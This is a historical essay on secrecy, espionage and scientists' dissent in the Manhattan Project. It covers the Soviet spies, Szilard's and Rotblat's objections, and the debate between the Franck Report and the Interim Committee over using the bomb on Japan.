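Hall arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard in January 1944, aged eighteen, and worked on experiments for the plutonium bomb. That autumn, on leave in New York, he approached Soviet representatives, and he later gave them information about implosion. Under the rules at Oak Ridge, a junior scientist like Hall might have known his own measurements and little else. He might not even have known he was working on a bomb, in which case he would have had no reason to worry about who controlled it. A stricter rule might therefore have stopped him altogether, but Los Alamos would have had to keep its loyal young physicists equally ignorant.

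Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist, already worked under something close to Groves's rule. Inference quotes Wellerstein's account of the badge system, in which technicians could know a good deal about their own jobs but nothing beyond them. The laboratory also excluded technicians from the colloquium. At the 1951 trial of his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius, Greenglass testified that he had passed on sketches of moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct the blast inward, and had given the couple a rough cross-section of the bomb in September 1945. The moulds came from his own workshop, so no need-to-know rule could have kept them from him. He had to piece together the cross-section from what other people knew, and stricter enforcement might have prevented that.

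Narrow leaks could confirm broader ones, a use that a need-to-know rule does not account for. Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet secret police chief, did not trust his agents. Holloway says Beria thought the Cambridge spies' information was too good and might be a trap, which is one reason Moscow did nothing at first with the MAUD report. A junior physicist's account of implosion or a machinist's drawing was more useful to him if it agreed with what Fuchs had said.

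Klehr and Haynes have since identified a fourth spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, a soldier trained in electrical engineering who helped monitor the ground shock from the July 1945 test. Their evidence comes from FBI files on a Communist lawyer. The lawyer wrote a note for an informant saying that Seborer "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned it. This claim is secondhand and too vague to show what information Seborer gave. Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of its wartime spies.

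### Hall's reasons

In a 1997 statement for the journalists Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, who told his story in their book *Bombshell*, Hall wrote that in 1944 he had feared an American monopoly on atomic weapons, especially if a depression followed the war. The Soviet Union was then an ally that had suffered terribly in fighting the Nazis. He said he had intended only a brief contact, to tell the Soviets that the project existed. He conceded that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state, but he was not ashamed of what he had done.

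Hall was not alone in fearing a nuclear monopoly. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, also thought the world safer with more than one nuclear power, according to Holloway. But this does not justify what Hall did. He gave away much more than the project's existence. He acted at nineteen, on a forecast about American politics that nobody else had a chance to question, and he could not take the information back if the forecast proved wrong. It went to the secret police of a dictatorship, and Hall had no say in how Stalin would use it. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within months of the first Soviet test. Some critics argue that the bomb emboldened him, though nobody can show that he would have refused without it.

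Hall's secrecy also separates him from the scientists who protested. Others can argue with a scientist who signs a petition or resigns, and his superiors can weigh his reasons and punish him if they choose. Hall secretly gave Moscow information that he thought Americans should not be allowed to monopolize. Because nobody in Washington knew what he had done, it could not start a debate there about the bomb and could only help the Soviet government catch up with the American one.

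### What Flerov read in the journals

The secrecy itself alerted Georgy Flerov to the American project. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, the same effect that later made the plutonium gun unworkable. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Soviet armed forces. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals, and concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and that their governments had classified the research.

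His reasoning depended on how much physicists had published before. The journals were full of fission papers in 1939, and such an exciting subject does not normally disappear from them within two years. The silence might also have been due to many American physicists leaving for other war work, such as radar. He could not infer from it how far the Americans had got, or whether a bomb would work. But it did suggest that somebody thought the subject worth hiding, which was what Bush and Conant had most reason to conceal. Breit's committee had no easy remedy. It could have let harmless fission papers through to keep up appearances, much as the Office of Censorship later advised Groves to allow some local news about Hanford, but even those might have helped a competent physicist.

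Flerov first wrote to his former chief, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a gun-type bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, he wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

Flerov's inference was correct, but it probably did not start the Soviet program. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to investigate whether a uranium bomb was possible. Holloway traces the order to intelligence about German work and to the physicist Abram Ioffe, who drafted it. The book review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* argues that Beria had alerted Stalin to the British and American plans early that year. The Wilson Center credits both Soviet scientists and spies' reports.

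### How much time the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which was 49 months after the American test (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). Holloway believes that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the work (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet project, wrote that espionage had let his scientists skip many laborious stages of research.

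Despite the spies' information, the Soviet bomb project was still small in early 1945, with perhaps 1,000 employees or fewer. In May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima had shown that it worked. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way.

Soviet physicists worked out some important ideas without spies. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would sustain an explosion, close to the MAUD report's figure. They built on a paper that Peierls had published in a British journal in 1939, after wondering whether he should.

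The Soviets' greatest difficulty after the war was finding uranium, which stolen drawings could not supply. In 1945 a Soviet mission found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany. Khariton recalled Kurchatov's estimate that it saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Wellerstein, quoted in Inference, stresses that the supply chains for bomb material are large and should be easier to control than information.

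The Soviets copied the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to finish quickly, but copying still took work. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) cites the historian Michael Gordin's point that Soviet epoxies, washers and solder differed from American ones, so engineers had to measure their properties again. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, and the project missed that date by two years. One plutonium reactor had to close for a year.

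Without the design information from Fuchs, the first Soviet test would probably have come one to two years later, or somewhat more if enriched uranium had accumulated slowly. The Soviets would probably have discovered the trouble with plutonium only once they had made some, and would then have faced the crisis that Los Alamos took about a year to resolve. Their alternative was a uranium gun, which needed no implosion, but Holloway says they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. This rough estimate leaves out whatever they gained from knowing early which production methods worked, which is harder to assess.

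Stolen information could also mislead. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets an account of Edward Teller's early scheme for a hydrogen bomb, which American scientists later found unworkable. Soviet leaders set up two groups to study the problem and showed the documents to only one. The design the Soviet Union tested first, in August 1953, came from Sakharov, who belonged to the other group.

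## Evasion, resignation and protest

Most of the scientists who objected to the way officials ran the Manhattan Project never thought of passing its secrets to anyone. Some ignored an order that they thought was slowing the work. Others complained to their superiors, resigned, or organized meetings with colleagues to discuss what the bomb would do to the world. Their motives were very different, though people often describe all of this as dissent. A physicist who broke a rule because it delayed the bomb wanted the project to succeed and objected only to its management, while one who no longer thought anyone should build the bomb objected to the project's purpose and may have had no complaint about its rules.

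### Working around an order

In 1942 the Met Lab had to choose a coolant for a reactor powerful enough to make plutonium in quantity. Officials mostly supported an engineering group that favoured helium. Eugene Wigner wanted water, and Szilard wanted a liquid alloy of bismuth and lead. That September, according to Szilard, officials told the laboratory to work seriously only on systems that could produce useful amounts of plutonium by spring 1944. They assumed that helium would meet that date.

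Szilard gave up some of his plans for bismuth, but work on water cooling continued. He later told Bush that if nobody had disobeyed the directive, du Pont would have had no water-cooled design to build. In November 1942 du Pont's engineers visited Chicago, spent a total of half an hour on the water and bismuth systems, and ranked water last of four possibilities. By January they had run into the difficulties with helium that the Chicago scientists had described in writing, and Wigner had a detailed water-cooled design ready. Du Pont adopted it in February for the Hanford reactors.

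Szilard is the only witness to this disobedience, and he wrote about it some seventeen months later to persuade Bush that the scientists had been right. He did not say who had disobeyed or how. He also wrote that Wigner, after much difficulty, had one engineer assigned to him, so somebody in authority let the work continue. Szilard's paraphrase of the directive covers only work "on an appreciable scale", which hardly describes one engineer and a handful of physicists. Wigner's group may have been using a loophole more than defying an order.

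The scientists who disobeyed the order did not object to the bomb. They wanted plutonium sooner and thought the order would delay it. Their success makes the disobedience look wise, but the example comes from Szilard, who had no reason to list cases in which scientists ignored an order and wasted their time.

Scientists also went around the chain of command to reach Bush. When Bush set up the Met Lab under Compton at the end of 1941, he gave the engineer Eger Murphree the authority to obtain its materials. At a meeting that Compton chaired at Columbia, the scientists agreed unanimously that dividing authority this way might wreck the project, but nobody recorded their opinion or sent it to Bush. Compton later wrote to ask for the authority himself, but his letter did not make clear that everyone competent to judge agreed with him. Bush learned of the problem gradually, and only through separate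 conversations with Wigner, Szilard and the physicist Edward Creutz. Szilard called this "a rather irregular procedure" and did not recommend it.

### Objecting through channels

Szilard also tried official channels, with little success. An "engineering council" met every week in Chicago to supervise the reactor designs, but it did not invite Wigner. Szilard protested several times and then wrote a memorandum to put his objection on record, but Wigner still received no invitation.

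When a visiting committee rejected bismuth cooling late in 1942, Szilard asked Compton for its reasons. Compton could only arrange an interview with Crawford Greenewalt of du Pont, who said the system would require uranium carbide, which would take a long time to develop. Szilard thought three people could have shown in six weeks that it didn't need carbide. But the laboratory had orders to put its whole effort into helium, so he had nobody to do the test.

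Szilard proposed two remedies to Bush in 1944. He wanted the government to leave about a tenth of the laboratories' effort free of directives. He also wanted a permanent board of experts to hear the scientists. The scientists would be free to discuss coming decisions across the projects and put their collective opinion on record, and officials would then have to follow that opinion or take full responsibility for rejecting it. His argument depended on his claim that scientists agreed more often than outsiders supposed. His only evidence was his own impression, which compartmentalization made hard to check.

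In June 1940 Urey chaired a committee of scientists that was supposed to advise Lyman Briggs. It met once and recommended spending about half a million dollars on a large reactor experiment. Some members were not American citizens of long standing, and officials dissolved the committee because they feared that Congress might later criticize money spent on the advice of foreigners. Wigner wrote to Briggs asking to be relieved of further uranium work and stayed away for about six months. He was among the first to leave the American effort in protest, in his case over the exclusion of people who wanted to help build the bomb.

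In January 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard wrote to Bush urging him to speed up work on the bomb. He argued that the public would not understand how destructive atomic weapons were, or make the sacrifices needed for peace, unless somebody used them in the current war. His biographer William Lanouette, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William Lanouette's Interview*, recorded in 2014, places a similar argument near the end of 1944 and says that Szilard dropped it within a month or so. By the spring of 1945 Szilard, the project's most persistent critic, had moved from attacking its rules to trying to prevent the bombing of Japan.

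### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos in December 1944. Writers often call him the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) publicly explained his decision for the first time, and cautioned that he had left out personal matters of some importance.

Joseph Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin that he had agreed to work on the bomb only because he feared that Germany would build one first (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded in 1989). *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, dates his first shock to March 1944, when he was living with James Chadwick, the head of the British team. Groves came to dinner and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat did not claim to remember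 his exact words. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying in their thousands every day. Niels Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, told him that he feared an arms race between East and West.

Rotblat could also see how much effort the Americans needed to build the bomb, which made a German bomb seem unlikely. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave. He had accepted the bomb as a deterrent to Hitler, and he objected to the purpose of the work once that justification had gone. In 1985 he admitted that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

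Groves's remark probably mattered less to Rotblat's decision to leave than the news about Germany. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, thinks it plausible that Groves said it, though he finds the story a little "too perfect". Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Rotblat stayed at Los Alamos for another eight months. Rotblat told an interviewer in the 1990s that he asked to leave a few days after Chadwick told him of an intelligence report that the Germans were not working on a bomb.

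Joseph Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown also argues that officials partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused British citizenship because he meant to go home to Poland, and Groves had made an exception to admit him. In late 1944, French scientists working with the British in Canada wanted to return to Paris and see Joliot, by then a known Communist, which caused a quarrel between London and Washington. Groves did not want people who knew about the bomb scattering around the world, so Chadwick had a diplomatic reason to remove anyone who wasn't British. Rotblat, however, recalled in an interview described by Digital Commonwealth that American authorities nearly prevented him from leaving. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers contradict parts of his account. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the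 circumstances far more complicated than Rotblat's version "but no less noble". Rotblat may have wanted to leave on principle while Chadwick was relieved to let him go.

### The file and the silence

When Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed him a thick file. Agents had concluded that Rotblat planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been visiting a friend in Santa Fe. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* names her as Elspeth Bobbs. Chadwick had permitted the visits, but they broke a security rule. In an unpublished article quoted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat wrote that he and his friend had discussed books, the war and his hopes of returning to Poland, but never the bomb. He suspected that someone had overheard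 them and distorted what they said.

The agents had recorded dates and details of supposed conversations, which allowed Rotblat to show that their accounts were false. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train between Washington and New York, and nobody ever found it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the accusation of spying kept him out of the United States until 1964.

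A resignation works as a protest when other people know the reason for it. Condon resigned in 1943 over the secrecy rules and living conditions at Los Alamos, and he at least put his complaint in a letter to Oppenheimer. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues that the original reason for building the bomb no longer applied, so they could not agree or argue with him, and the public did not hear his story for forty years.

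Rotblat wondered why others who shared his fear of Germany had stayed. He was banned from discussing his decision to leave, so he had to rely on conversations from before and long after it. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some people expected it to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work, but he could hardly have known this because the ban kept him from asking them.

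### Wilson's meeting and the Jeffries report

Rotblat had worked in the cyclotron group led by Robert Wilson, who took a more public approach. Wilson put up notices at Los Alamos for a meeting on how the "gadget", the laboratory's word for the bomb, would affect civilization. Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of it but attended. Accounts differ on the date, from late 1944 to the spring of 1945, and on how many people came.

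The date matters because Germany did not surrender until May 1945, and a meeting in 1944 would have come before most of the staff could be sure that the original threat had gone. According to Wilson, Oppenheimer argued that the world had to know about the bomb before governments founded the United Nations, or they would plan the peace without knowing about it. This argument fits early 1945 somewhat better, because the Allies did not set the date of the founding conference until February.

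Wilson's meeting was an open discussion, inside the laboratory, of the purpose of the work. No one else at Los Alamos is known to have organized as much during the war. But it did not turn into opposition. Oppenheimer's argument gave people worried about the bomb a reason to finish it, and Wilson accepted that argument. He later regretted not leaving when Germany was defeated.

Scientists at the Met Lab organized with official approval. In the summer of 1944 Zay Jeffries, a General Electric metallurgist who advised the laboratory, suggested to Compton that a committee study the future of atomic research. The committee, which included Fermi and Franck, delivered a secret report in November, *Prospectus on Nucleonics*, now usually known as the Jeffries report. Much of it covered postwar research and industry. The committee also warned that other countries could develop atomic weapons and that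 an American lead would not provide lasting security, and it called for some form of international control.

The committee dealt with the years after the war and opposed neither the secrecy rules nor the bomb. But it brought senior scientists together to write down their views on politics as well as physics, which Szilard had been asking officials to allow since 1940. Scientists at Chicago could build on that practice in 1945, when they took up the question of whether to drop the bomb on Japan.

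### Why Chicago protested more

The simplest explanation for the greater dissent in Chicago is that scientists there had more time. Byers (2002) notes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that the Met Lab had solved its main problems by 1944, so its staff began to discuss what would happen after the war. Scientists at Los Alamos were still racing to assemble the bombs. Feynman, who worked there, told the BBC shortly before his death that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

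Los Alamos had more free discussion than Groves allowed almost anywhere else, so free discussion does not explain the difference. Rotblat remembered evening gatherings there of twenty or twenty-five people, sometimes including Oppenheimer and Bohr, who discussed subjects such as whether to divide Germany after the war but mostly did not talk about the bomb. Oppenheimer's authority probably played a part too, as it did at Wilson's meeting. The staff trusted him, and he could answer their doubts in person.

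Chicago's scientists did not have the same trust in their superiors. Their dispute with Washington in September 1942 over moving the experimental reactor to Tennessee nearly became "an open revolt", in Szilard's words. In 1943 a large group spent four months designing a reactor cooled by heavy water. After hearing from them, an advisory committee recommended continuing the design and bringing in a company to build the reactor, but the laboratory soon received orders to stop. Szilard said that the episode destroyed many people's faith in the project's leadership. He added that Fermi and Wigner privately did not regret the decision, because they thought the work was too badly organized to succeed.

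Security rules slowed protest in Chicago but did not prevent it. *The early development of neutron diffraction* reports that there was little compartmentalization within the laboratory's scientific groups, but the Army ordered people to meet only in twos and threes. John Simpson, one of the younger physicists, recalled that security conditions kept him from knowing that Franck and Szilard were already discussing the same questions. The younger scientists held seminars despite the order, at first without their seniors' help, and later joined forces with them.

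### Surveillance, internment and the "doubts"

Groves saw Szilard as a security problem almost from their first meeting, in Chicago on 5 October 1942. That month he drafted a letter to the Attorney General that called Szilard an "enemy alien" and proposed interning him for the rest of the war. He never sent it. The Department of Energy attributes this to a hurried telegram from Compton, while Lanouette says that Groves took the request to the office of the Secretary of War, who refused it on Compton's advice. In both accounts, Compton protected Szilard, who had often complained about how the laboratory was run.

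Agents kept Szilard under surveillance. In June 1943 security officials recommended stopping because they had found nothing. Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", since a spy would need only one letter or telephone call every three months. By that reasoning no amount of surveillance could ever clear Szilard, although a careful spy can leave few traces. Groves had far more reason to find him irritating than to suspect him. Meanwhile agents missed Fuchs and Hall, who did not complain but were spying for the Soviet Union.

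Groves also had power over Szilard's livelihood. In 1943 the two men argued about Szilard's patent on the chain reaction, which Groves wanted him to sign over for nothing. Szilard asked for the several thousand dollars he had spent on the research since 1934. The project took him off its payroll during the dispute, which lasted into early 1944, and he went on working without pay. Eventually the Army covered his expenses and he signed. After the war Groves told Nichols not to renew Szilard's contract.

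In November 1946, as Groves prepared to hand the project over to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, he wrote to its chairman, David Lilienthal, that he had cleared certain people despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty". He had needed their skills, or had lacked time to investigate them fully. Since the FBI would now investigate the staff, he saw no reason the commission could not get rid of these people.

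Wellerstein guesses that Groves meant people like Szilard, Oppenheimer's brother Frank and the physicist Philip Morrison, and possibly even Compton, who had signed too many petitions for the security officers' liking. Groves named nobody in the letter, so it can't show that he wanted to punish protest. But "associations" was broad enough to cover a scientist's politics as well as any contact with spies. Lilienthal replied that Groves had kept many of these people on long after Hiroshima and so could not have thought them very dangerous. Groves answered that removing them took time. At Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing, he denied writing the letter to protect himself and said he had put his warning in writing to make Lilienthal act "whether he wanted to do it or not".

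## The argument against using the bomb without warning

In the spring of 1945 some of the Met Lab's scientists turned from complaining about how officials ran the project to asking what the government would do with the bomb. Franck chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard, Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist who wrote most of its report. On 11 June *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. Rabinowitch later wrote that the emphasis on Japan came from Franck and Szilard. Most of the report concerns the years after the war, and its advice about Japan follows from what the committee expected to happen then.

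The argument appeals more to American interests than to the rights of the people living in the target cities. The committee did call the bomb "indiscriminate" and wrote of "wholesale destruction of civilian life", but in both places it was predicting how foreign governments and American voters would react. It made one of its main points "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". Szilard also had a moral objection, which he raised in a petition that July, but a Secretary of War was probably more likely to listen to an argument about national security.

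### Why the secret would not last

The committee concluded that keeping its discoveries secret could protect the United States for only a few years. British scientists already knew the basic science, though not all the engineering, and French physicists could catch up quickly. Soviet physicists had understood the main facts in 1940 and could repeat the American work within a few years, whatever the Americans did to hide it. Secrets would be harder to keep in peacetime, because the project's scientists would scatter to universities and many would keep working on closely related problems.

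Buying up the world's uranium would not work either. Friendly countries controlled the largest known deposits, but Czechoslovakia had old mines, and the committee thought the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, very likely had large reserves of its own.

The committee argued that building more bombs than anyone else would not prevent a surprise attack on the United States, because an enemy could hide bombs in American cities and explode them all at once. Without an international agreement, the only protection its members could see was to spread the country's industry and population over a much larger area. They knew this was drastic, and raised it to show the alternative to an agreement.

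The Franck Report predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the United States first revealed that it had the weapon. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

The rest of the argument depends on these forecasts. If the United States could have kept the secret for several decades, it could have used the bomb at once and relied on its monopoly afterwards. It would have had little need for an agreement with the Soviet Union, so it would have mattered little whether a surprise attack made one harder to reach.

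Senior officials mostly accepted this starting point. In September 1944 Bush and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum on the limits of secrecy, the danger of an arms race and the need for international inspection (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). On 25 April 1945 Stimson told Truman it was "practically certain" that the United States could not keep sole control of the bomb indefinitely. He and the Chicago scientists disagreed about what to do during the few years they both expected the monopoly to last.

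### Two reasons to wait

The committee then considered what the United States should do if an agreement to control nuclear weapons was possible. It argued that such an agreement would require other countries to trust American promises, and that they would hardly trust a nation that had been capable of "secretly preparing and suddenly releasing" such a weapon. The committee compared the bomb to poison gas, which the United States held in large quantities but had not used. Polls showed that Americans would oppose using gas even if it shortened the war with Japan.

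The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, the wartime alliance. The United States could then offer to give up the weapon if other countries joined in supervising it. The committee said the government might still bomb Japan after the demonstration if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a certain region.

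The committee thought the case for an early attack was even weaker if an agreement was unlikely. An arms race would then be inevitable, and the United States should delay it as long as possible. Within five or six years, it could learn to make bomb material from the common forms of uranium and thorium and build up a very large stockpile. Other countries would meanwhile have to rely on guesswork, without knowing for certain that the "thing does work".

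A surprise attack in the summer of 1945 therefore looked like a mistake on either assumption. But one assumption called for demonstrating the bomb to the world, and the other called for keeping it secret. The committee did not say which assumption it thought more likely. It also admitted that during a delay the public might not pay for more research on a weapon it had never seen, enough information might leak to start an arms race anyway, and the secrecy itself could make other countries suspicious.

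The committee said that secrecy could not last and that delay would still be useful. These claims are consistent because they refer to two different secrets. Physicists in several countries knew the science of fission, but no government could be sure that a program costing billions would end in a working bomb until one exploded.

The committee also anticipated the objection that the project had cost too much to leave the bomb unused. It wrote that Americans would understand that a country sometimes prepares a weapon only for an extreme emergency. Groves held the opposite view. According to his own record, quoted by Byers, he told the undersecretary of war in March 1945 that holding back would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work.

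### The Interim Committee and the demonstration

By 11 June the government had already received advice to do what Franck's committee opposed. Stimson had formed the Interim Committee in early May with Truman's approval, according to OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*. The committee met with the Scientific Panel on 31 May. Its members wanted the greatest possible psychological effect, and agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses. Burr reports that the historian Barton Bernstein calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the houses would be full of civilians.

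On 1 June James Byrnes, who represented Truman on the committee and soon became his Secretary of State, proposed that the bomb "be used against Japan as soon as possible", and the others agreed. According to *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947), the committee recommended, unanimously at the time, that the military use the bomb soon, on a war plant surrounded by or next to buildings that were easy to damage, and without warning Japan what kind of weapon it was.

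Stimson wrote that the committee had "carefully considered" a demonstration and a detailed warning. Atomic Archive's account suggests a less careful discussion. On 31 May, Lawrence suggested a demonstration, and the group discussed it over lunch and rejected it. They worried that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners of war into the area, and that the weapon would lose its power to shock.

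Officials already feared a dud in May 1943, when the Military Policy Committee considered dropping the first bomb on a concentration of Japanese ships, in water deep enough that the enemy could not easily recover it if it failed. Stimson explained in 1947 that even a successful test in New Mexico would not prove that a particular bomb would explode when dropped from an aircraft, since the mechanism for exploding it at a set height could not be tested on the ground. He thought that nothing would do more harm than announcing a demonstration that then failed.

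Most of these objections apply to an announced drop over Japan, but they are much weaker against an explosion in an American desert, which Franck's committee would also have accepted. Japanese gunners could not have reached it, no prisoners would have been nearby, and the device could have stood on the ground. The July test in New Mexico was close to what the committee had in mind, but without the foreign observers.

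The doubt that a distant explosion would sway Japan's leaders is harder to answer. Even after Hiroshima was bombed, they sent Nishina to investigate, so they would probably have been slow to believe reports from a desert on the other side of the world. Franck's committee could reply that it wanted the demonstration mainly to win the trust of other nations. But Lawrence had wanted one to make Japan surrender, and officials judged every proposal for a demonstration by whether it would do that.

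Stimson also said there were "no bombs to waste". He was right about early August, but the shortage would not have lasted long. *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Wellerstein's collection of documents for his book on Truman and the bomb, quotes the schedule that reached Stimson on 24 July.

The uranium bomb would be ready in the Pacific in early August, the first plutonium bomb about 6 August and a second about 24 August, with perhaps three more in September and seven or more in December. Using one of the first two bombs in a demonstration would have left only one until later in August. The invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November, and Byers thinks there would have been time to try a demonstration. But the war would have continued in the meantime, and more people would have died.

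Szilard later lost interest in a demonstration. In a 1960 interview he said he did not believe it had been "the real issue", because threatening violence to force a sudden end to the war was as immoral as using it. He thought the United States should have negotiated.

### The Scientific Panel's reply

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide told him, untruthfully, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. In a covering note, Compton criticized the committee for ignoring the lives that using the bomb would probably save. He also wrote that if nobody used it in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next.

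Byers points out that Compton was wrong to say the committee had not mentioned saving lives or giving a warning. It had written that the loss of trust might outweigh "the saving of American lives", and it meant a demonstration to be the warning. But Compton's complaint had some substance. The committee was asking the government to accept a possibly longer war in return for a better chance of peace afterwards, and it did not try to estimate how many people might die in a longer war or how much the chance of peace would improve.

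The Panel replied on 16 June with *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). Like Franck's committee, it wanted the first use of the bomb to improve international relations, but it also recognised a duty to save American lives. It reported that its colleagues' opinions ranged from support for a purely technical demonstration to support for whatever military use would best bring about surrender. Those who favoured military use believed it would improve the prospects for peace, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The Panel was closer to that view. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

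The two groups of scientists made opposite predictions. Franck's committee expected a surprise attack to frighten other governments away from an agreement, while the Panel expected it to show them why they needed one. Neither group offered much evidence, and there was probably little available.

The Panel's members also wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems that atomic power had created. As physicists they were qualified to judge whether a bomb would explode, but they were only about as qualified as any well-informed citizen to judge whether an explosion in a desert would persuade the Japanese cabinet. Franck's committee had made a similar disclaimer, but said its members had a duty to speak because they were among the few people who knew of the danger.

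The Panel also recommended that, before using the bomb, the government tell the Soviet Union, France and China, as well as Britain, that the weapon might be ready during the war, and ask them how they could all cooperate. Its critics tend to forget this recommendation. On 21 June the Interim Committee repeated its advice to use the bomb at the earliest opportunity. It also recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at the coming conference of Allied leaders in Potsdam. This met the Panel's request only in part.

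### Bard's dissent and Stimson's defence

Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, had voted with the rest of the Interim Committee on 1 June. On 27 June he wrote a memorandum asking the government to give Japan a "preliminary warning", so that the United States could keep its position as a "great humanitarian nation". He had heard discussions that Franck's committee had not, so nobody could attribute his objection to a lack of information. He also asked for less than the Chicago scientists did, since a warning would not use up a bomb or rule out an attack.

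George Harrison, who ran the committee in Stimson's absence, sent Bard's memorandum to Stimson the next day, two days after sending him a summary of the Franck Report's main arguments. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report itself, but he had the summary almost six weeks before Hiroshima.

On 26 July, ten days after the New Mexico test, the Allies issued the Potsdam ultimatum, which threatened the "utter devastation of the Japanese homeland" but did not mention an atomic bomb. Stimson had sent Truman a draft ultimatum on 2 July, explaining in his covering letter that it did not refer to any new weapon. He added, according to the State Department's *Department of the Army Files*, that the text would "of course" have to change if the Allies issued it in conjunction with the bomb's use.

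Stimson published his defence in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947, after church groups and writers had begun to criticize the bombings. He called the destruction of the two cities "our least abhorrent choice" and said his chief purpose had been to end the war with as few American soldiers killed as possible. He wrote that Japan had about five million men under arms, and that the planned invasion might last until late 1946 and cause over a million American casualties. He believed that only a tremendous shock would make the Emperor and his advisers surrender, and that this shock would save many times more lives, Japanese as well as American, than it took.

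By his account, the fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had done more damage and caused more casualties than the bomb did at Hiroshima, yet Japan fought on. He argued that the bomb worked because a single aircraft had caused such destruction with one bomb, and the Japanese could not know how few bombs the Americans had.

In his article, Stimson described the Franck Report, without naming it, as a memorandum that "questioned using the bomb at all against the enemy", though the Franck committee had allowed for use after a demonstration. He quoted the Panel's reply at length but left out its first recommendation, which included telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. He also wrote that using the bomb had been the "common objective, throughout the war", but in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed only that it "might perhaps, after mature consideration," be used against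 the Japanese.

Above all, Stimson did not discuss whether a surprise attack would make international control harder to achieve, although he had used similar reasoning in private. On 6 June he told Truman that he worried about how the bombing of Japanese cities was affecting the reputation of the United States. In July he had Kyoto taken off the target list, partly because he feared that destroying the old capital would leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against the Soviet Union. Franck's committee had made the same kind of long-range argument about using the bomb without warning.

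### The forecasts and what happened

The committee was right that the secret would not last. It had forecast three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. But the committee had said that Soviet scientists could build a bomb by themselves, and Fuchs probably saved them a year or two. Without his help, the forecast would have been somewhat too short, though still much closer than the assumption behind any plan that relied on a long monopoly. The committee was also right that the Soviet Union would find uranium.

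The Franck Report underestimated the bomb's power. It said that in ten years a weapon with 20 kilograms of material might equal 20,000 tons of TNT. Five weeks later the device tested in New Mexico, with about six kilograms of plutonium, released energy that Groves estimated as equal to 15,000 to 20,000 tons. Los Alamos had not been sure of the result either, but the 1943 agreement between the laboratories had barred the Chicago scientists from discussing weapons with the people best able to guess.

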